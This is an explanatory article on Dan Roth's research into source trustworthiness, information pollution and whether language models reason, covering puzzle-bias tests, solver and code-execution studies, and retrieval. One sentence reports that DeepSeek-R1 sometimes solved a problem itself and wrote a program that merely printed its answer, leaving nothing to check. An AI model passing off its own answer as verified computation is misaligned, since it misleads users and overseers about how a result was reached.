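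Data on which city was larger in 2,500 pairs raised Investment's accuracy to 89.9 per cent. The rule that cities grow is often false, and applying it in every round lowered accuracy to 85.4 per cent. Applying it only once, at the end, raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent because its errors could no longer spread from claim to claim.

Background knowledge made the most difference when the user disagreed with the majority. Pasternack and Roth looked for British spellings in a collection of texts that mostly used American ones, and voting found the British form only 13.5 per cent of the time. Their best method reached 80.7 per cent when given 100 known British spellings and rules such as "colour" implying "colourful". They present this as finding the truth from the user's point of view, which is reasonable for spelling, but a user who enters false facts will get back beliefs that fit them.

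### When sources copy one another

Fact-finders treat agreement between sources as evidence, which leads to errors if the sources agree because they copied. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all of them. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copied from it, so each mistake gets three of the five votes and voting gets those three researchers wrong.

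Sums makes this worse. If every claim starts equal, the sources' trust scores in the second round, before scaling, are 13, 11, 17, 17 and 15. The only fully accurate source ranks fourth, with 13, and the copied errors gain more support in the next round.

Dong and colleagues use shared mistakes to look for copying, since a question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20 per cent of the time, with ten equally likely wrong answers to each question. Two of them will give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2²/10, or 0.004. If one source copies 80 per cent of its entries from the other, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 0.161, which is about 40 times as high. A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely with copying as without (0.768 against 0.64), so it is weak evidence of copying.

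Detecting copying and identifying wrong answers depend on each other, so the program alternates between them, using each estimate to improve the other. In the example, ignoring the two copiers corrects two of the three errors. For the last researcher, three different employers then have one vote each, and the program chooses the first source's answer because that source has been the most accurate.

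Pasternack and Roth left this method out of their 2010 comparison because its model of copying did not suit their data. *Latent Credibility Analysis* (Pasternack and Roth, 2013) addressed a different weakness, that a trust score of 6 has no clear meaning. Its simplest new model gives each source a probability of stating the truth and assumes that the source otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time backs one, and three sources that are each right 60 per cent of the time back the other. The odds are 9 to 1 for the first answer and 1.5³, or about 3.4, to 1 for the second, so the model gives the single source's answer a probability of about 73 per cent.

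The new models outperformed the best fact-finders on four real datasets, including ones on book authors and stock predictions. But they still assume that sources make their claims independently. If the three weaker sources had copied from one another, the odds for the second answer should be only 1.5 to 1. Pasternack and Roth acknowledged that copying matters in areas such as blogs, and left it to future models.

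### Information pollution

At Penn, Roth continued this work under the name "information pollution". Google gave him $900,000 to study it from 2017 to 2019, and a National Science Foundation grant on the subject runs from 2022 to 2026. The aim was now more to show readers the different positions on a disputed claim than to pick one true claim.

*Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019) proposes that a program should take a claim, find a small but varied set of perspectives on it, merge those that make the same point, decide whether each supports or opposes the claim, and find a paragraph of evidence for each. Merging is difficult because two statements can make the same point in response to one claim but different points in response to another. *PerspectroScope* (2019) turned the idea into a demonstration that people could try with their own claims.

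Both approaches work only if the claim is open to debate. *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* leaves aside how to tell disputed claims from those with a straightforward answer. Without that step, a program could present a settled question as if it had two reasonable sides.

The problem became practical during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public faced hundreds of preliminary research papers and conflicting official guidelines. In July 2020 Roth's group was building a search platform for questions about the virus, according to *Navigating 'Information Pollution' With the Help of Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez, 2020). It was meant to show the perspectives on each question with their evidence, and to indicate how trustworthy each source was. This combined the newer work on perspectives with the older idea of scoring sources.

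### Amazon

Roth joined Amazon in February 2021 as an Amazon Scholar, a position for academics who keep their university jobs. In July he also became science lead for language processing at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services. He was a vice president and distinguished scientist there from June 2022 until June 2024. He kept his Penn chair throughout. In 2023 he started a project for the US Office of Naval Research on decomposition, planning and quantitative reasoning. The project's title and that of his 1994 paper with Khardon both begin with "Learning to Reason".

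These were the years in which Amazon brought out its first generative AI products for business customers:

| Product | What it is | Announced | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | A cloud service for using AI models from Amazon and other companies | April 2023 | September 2023 |
| Titan | Amazon's own family of models, available through Bedrock | April 2023 | From September 2023, model by model |
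| Amazon Q | An assistant for office work and programming | November 2023 | April 2024 |

The University of Pennsylvania's *Dan Roth* page credits him with leading "the scientific effort" behind all three. Oracle's biography of him uses almost the same words, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Oracle's *Yassine Benajiba* page describes a similar role for Benajiba in part of this work, saying he "led the science" behind Titan, Agents and Guardrails on Bedrock as a senior manager at AWS. Agents carry out tasks in several steps, and Guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs. Both accounts can be true, since a vice president and a manager can lead the same project at different levels, but they make it hard to tell what Roth contributed personally.

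### Oracle

Roth then became Chief AI Scientist at Oracle, which sells databases, business software and cloud computing. Oracle's *Dan Roth* page and his Penn biography both give this title but no start date. He held the post by 24 April 2025, within about ten months of leaving Amazon. That day he was due to meet researchers at an Oracle event at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. ICLR's listing for the event, *Oracle AI Science Social*, also names Sujith Ravi, Oracle's vice president of AI science.

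Benajiba also moved to Oracle, where he leads research teams in the cloud business. They work on a platform for AI agents, on guardrails and responsible AI, on programs that extract information from documents, and on facial biometrics and public safety.

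## What Roth says about language models and reasoning

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out instructions. In *Reasoning Myths about Language Models*, a lecture at Penn two months before he left Amazon, Roth (2024) warned that their fluency had made it harder to distinguish producing language from other abilities. He returned to the subject in *On The Myths of Reasoning Language Models* at Rutgers in February 2025, *On Reasoning LLMs* at the data-mining conference KDD later that year, *On Retrieving & Reasoning LLMs* at Edinburgh in November and *On Reasoning & Retrieving LLMs* at Duke in February 2026.

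In nearly identical abstracts for his Edinburgh and Duke lectures, Roth distinguishes writing fluently from understanding a text, finding and using knowledge, and reasoning about the world. He argues that AI systems still have difficulty supporting important decisions reliably and consistently. He says the reasons, which range from computational complexity to the disorder of real-world data, "are here to stay". He advises using LLMs for what they do well and delegating decisions to special-purpose models and solvers.

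These lectures are about reliability, and Roth describes his recent work in the same terms on his home page. He calls the approach neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or solvers. He also credits his own earlier work, including constrained conditional models, with "establishing the foundations of Neuro-Symbolic AI". That is generous to himself, since Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik were already combining rules with neural networks in the early 1990s.

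Oracle, Roth's employer, has a commercial interest in this view. In October 2026, Loaiza and Colgan promised in *Announcing: Oracle Deep Trust AI architecture* to build trust into the data and application layers, whichever AI model a customer uses. But Roth was giving the lecture before he joined Oracle.

### What counts as reasoning

Roth defined a reasoning problem in a 2026 interview with Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. In Appen's summary, it is a problem whose answer "can be derived or proved through a formal system". Deciding whether three meetings fit into an afternoon would count, but deciding whether a novel is sad would not. The formal system can also involve probabilities. Roth's research group, CCG (2026), describes a method called BIRD, in which an LLM suggests the factors behind an uncertain decision and a Bayesian network built from those factors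 estimates the probabilities.

The definition covers problems but doesn't specify how a program must solve them. This makes it easy to confuse the dispute over whether a model gets derivable answers right with the dispute over whether it derived them. Tests can show whether the answers are right, but they give much weaker evidence about how the model reached them.

According to Appen, an LLM working alone can't handle some classes of reasoning problem, but a complete AI system can handle all of them by passing parts of the task to solvers. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because some classes of formal problem have no general method of solution, and Roth's own hardness results from the 1990s apply to any fast program, including solvers and neural networks.

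### Changing the names in a puzzle

In *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024), Roth and seven colleagues tested whether LLMs follow the logic of a puzzle or recognise its wording. They changed details that should not affect the answer and counted how often a model's answer went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.

Many of their puzzles follow a famous one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In it, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? People tend to choose the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

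In one experiment, the researchers showed each model a solved example, either the original Linda problem or a version about someone called Bob, and then gave it 500 new puzzles of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 puzzles with the Linda example but not the Bob one, and 13 with the Bob example but not the Linda one. If the name made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal. Across nine models and two styles of prompt, switching to the Bob example significantly lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. GPT-4o was one of the exceptions when it answered directly (14 against 18), but its accuracy fell significantly when the prompt told it to think step by step (64 against 22).

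Another experiment replaced the tempting extra detail, such as Linda's feminism, with an irrelevant one. Of 400 puzzles, GPT-4o solved 360 only in the irrelevant version and 5 only in the tempting one when it was given no examples. With three solved examples, those counts fell to 1 and 0, so the weakness almost disappeared. The evidence on celebrity names is also weaker than the paper's text suggests. Jiang and colleagues write that they rejected every null hypothesis there, but their full results show a significant effect in only 19 of 54 comparisons.

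Roth and his co-authors concluded that LLMs are "not yet genuine reasoners". Their standard is strict, since a person who falls for the feminist bank teller puzzle also fails it. The models they tested are also out of date, and newer ones have proved previously unproved theorems, which they cannot have done by recognising a familiar puzzle. Contamination remains a concern for ordinary benchmarks, though. SPENCE, a 2026 paper that Roth co-wrote, varies the syntax of database questions to detect whether a model has already seen them or similar ones in training.

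Jeanine Sinanan-Singh, Appen's research director for generative AI, made the related point in the interview that changing names and numbers can expose brittle pattern-matching, but passing such a test does not prove that a model reasons.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose someone types: "Book an hour with Ana and Ben on Monday between 9 and 5, as late as possible. Ana is busy until noon and from 2 to 3. Ben has lunch from 12 to 1 and leaves at 4." In the arrangement Roth recommends, an LLM first turns this into constraints on s, the hour at which the meeting starts:

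| Request | Constraint (24-hour clock) |
|---|---|
| Between 9 and 5 | s ≥ 9 and s + 1 ≤ 17 |
| Ana is busy until noon and from 2 to 3 | s ≥ 12, and either s + 1 ≤ 14 or s ≥ 15 |
| Ben has lunch from 12 to 1 | s + 1 ≤ 12 or s ≥ 13 |
| Ben leaves at 4 | s + 1 ≤ 16 |
| As late as possible | Make s as large as possible |

A solver then looks for the largest whole number that satisfies every constraint. Ana's morning rules out 9, 10 and 11, Ben's lunch rules out 12, Ana's second appointment rules out 14, and a meeting at 16 would run past Ben's departure. That leaves 13 and 15, so the solver returns 15. A separate program can check this answer by putting 15 into each constraint. The LLM replies "Monday at 3 pm".

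Suppose the LLM translates "leaves at 4" as s ≤ 16, confusing the start of the meeting with its end. The solver returns 16. The check passes because it uses the same wrong constraint, and the user gets a booking for 4 pm, when Ben leaves. Other mistakes are easier to notice, because a misspelt command stops the program with an error and contradictory constraints have no solution.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found the same pattern in tests on calendars, trips, meetings and logic puzzles. They let each LLM rewrite its program up to five times if the program crashed or found no plan, which fixed most of those failures. The solver could not detect a wrong plan, so wrong plans triggered no revision. In a sample of the mistakes in meaning, wrongly written constraints accounted for 95 per cent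 of those by Qwen3, a Chinese model. One program treated a start time as an end time.

One way to reduce the problem is to translate less into formal logic. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) describes Logitext, a program that leaves some requirements in plain language. A logic solver proposes true-or-false values that satisfy the formal constraints. An LLM-based solver then tries to write text that fits both those values and the plain-language requirements, and revises the text if it doesn't. This would suit a requirement such as "the reply must be polite", but the logic solver's guarantee covers only the formal constraints.

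### Does handing over the work help?

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Roth's group, examined why LLMs do better when they can write programs. Writing code might help a model organise its thinking, or the benefit might come from a computer running the code. The study compared three set-ups. In the first, the model worked out the answer in words. In the second, it wrote a Python program and traced through it in words, without running it. In the third, a computer ran the same program.

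Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Tasks, by the computing time they need | In words | Tracing its own code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| Constant time, such as arithmetic (3) | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Proportional to n log n, such as some sorting (5) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Proportional to n² (16) | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
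| NP-hard (6) | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Writing a program made almost no difference unless a computer ran it. In 33.1 per cent of attempts, running the program gave the right answer when the model's own tracing of it did not. The reverse happened in 1.6 per cent.

The gain was largest on the NP-hard tasks, the hardest in theory. The models' programs could use PuLP, a library for integer linear programming, the technique Roth and Yih applied to language in 2004. The zeros for n log n tasks are odd, because a correct sorting program runs almost instantly. Of the programs that failed, 70 per cent ran but gave a wrong answer, and only 9 per cent ran out of time. Tong and colleagues conclude that such errors often come from how the model specified the program, which is again a problem of translation.

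The six models were mostly small or old. In a smaller test on 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 per cent in words and 54.0 per cent with running code, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7 and 77.5 per cent. But the last figure covers only 138 of the problems, apparently because the scoring excluded unreadable answers. Opus 4.6 got 174 problems right in words and 107 with code, so code's advantage for that model is doubtful. GPT-5.4 got more right with code, 175 to 149.

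Amonkar and colleagues found the opposite of Roth's group. They compared six LLMs on four kinds of problem, and translating the problem for a solver or into a program did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations. (Their separate counts for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and other models add up to 16.) In 10 of 12 combinations, models that wrote Python solved less than half as many of the most constrained problems as of the least constrained ones, even though translation should have an advantage on problems with many constraints. The work of writing down constraints grows only in proportion to their number, while the search for a solution can grow exponentially. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, sometimes worked out an answer itself and wrote a program that just printed it, which left nothing to check.

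The two studies are compatible if most of the difficulty lies in translation. Tong and colleagues used standard algorithmic tasks with precise inputs, which are hard to misunderstand. Most of Amonkar and colleagues' problems were everyday requests, and four of their six models were reasoning models. So Roth's advice works best when the problem already has an exact form, which many business requests lack.

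### Retrieval and hidden failures

A solver also needs the right facts. Much of what a company wants to know is in private databases, documents and email that were not in the LLM's training data. According to Appen, Roth says this information is still difficult to find because people describe what they need in different words from those in the source. A manager who asks which customers left last quarter may need a column called "cst_st_cd", in which 4 stands for a closed account. The evidence may also be spread over several tables, or the sources may contradict one another, a problem Roth addressed in his work on which sources to believe.

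One remedy Roth discusses is to add descriptions, summaries and likely questions to the data in advance, so that a search has more to match. This also leaves the program less to work out while the user waits. His group's REaR method finds tables that match a question, adds others that can be joined to them, and removes the weak candidates, all without an LLM. Another of the group's methods, LogiCoL, trains a search program to apply "and", "or" and "not" in a query.

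CCG also describes MoNaCo, a set of 1,315 questions whose answers draw on dozens or even hundreds of web pages. The best of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o3, gave a perfect answer to 38.7 per cent of them, though OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

According to Appen, one of Roth's most important points is that some failures are hard to notice. A user who knows the answer will notice a mistake, but one who asks for a financial analysis drawn from several internal systems may not be able to. A good average benchmark score does not help that user find the bad answer, so Roth's argument implies that systems need checks while they are running. He also expects model size to matter less as developers concentrate on consistency, cost and detecting failures.

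His group has tested one such check, which compares an LLM's direct answer to a question with the answer it gives when the question is broken into smaller steps. The check treats a disagreement as a sign that the model has made something up. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), which Roth co-wrote, found this a stronger signal than earlier methods such as comparing repeated answers. Agreement is less informative, because both answers come from the same model and may contain the same mistake.

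### The case that language models reason

An LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which limits what it can work out in one step, but it can write down intermediate results and use them later. TalTech's lecture slides *Reasoning in LLMs* point out that this changes what a model can compute. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation if it can write polynomially many steps. Their theorem does not show that training produces such a network. The slides add that the written steps can be a justification made up afterwards, so they are an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer.

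Defenders of LLMs also question the tests. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. A reply, summarised on the event page *Large Reasoning Models*, argued that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. It also argued that the models had run out of space to write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or 32,767 for 15. Models did much better when they could write a program that generates the moves, which is close to what Roth recommends. Samy Bengio, one of the Apple researchers, still described the limits of LLMs on mathematics problems and logic puzzles in a 2026 conference talk, *Reasoning with LLMs*.

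The best evidence that LLMs can reason comes from new mathematics. Computational Complexity's September 2026 blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports that OpenAI had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow and written the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem, in a project that also uses Lean.

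Proving a theorem is a reasoning problem by Roth's definition. In the scheduling example, the LLM translates the problem and the solver searches for a solution. When a model finds a new proof, it does much of the searching itself, and Lean checks the result. Such proofs are evidence against low estimates of what models can find on their own. They also support Roth's emphasis on checking, because Lean can catch a faulty step that a human reader might miss.

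Mathematics also avoids most of the translation problem. A request like "find a good time for everyone" has no agreed formal version, but a famous conjecture already has a precise statement that experts can compare with the Lean version.

### What hardness results can show

Roth's appeal to computational complexity is only as strong as the assumptions behind the hardness results. Some results in the field assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method for solving 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses with three variables each has a satisfying assignment. *Hardness and The Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Temper, 2025) explains how researchers use the hypothesis to prove that, if it is true, other problems need at least a certain amount of time.

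Refuting the hypothesis would remove the support for those proofs, but not for proofs that rely only on P ≠ NP. As Lukas explains in his notes, the hypothesis is the stronger claim, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis without running in polynomial time. With 1,024 variables, it would still need more than 10³⁰ steps. Roth's results from the 1990s do not depend on the hypothesis.

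But those results apply only to the worst case, and many everyday instances are easy. Roth and Yih's solver worked well in practice, and programs in Tong and colleagues' study solved most of the NP-hard problems. So complexity alone does not prove that an ordinary request is too hard for an LLM, and a hard case will slow down a solver too. Roth's better argument is that a solver's failures are easier to notice, because a solver that runs out of time returns no answer, while an LLM may return a wrong answer that looks like a correct one.
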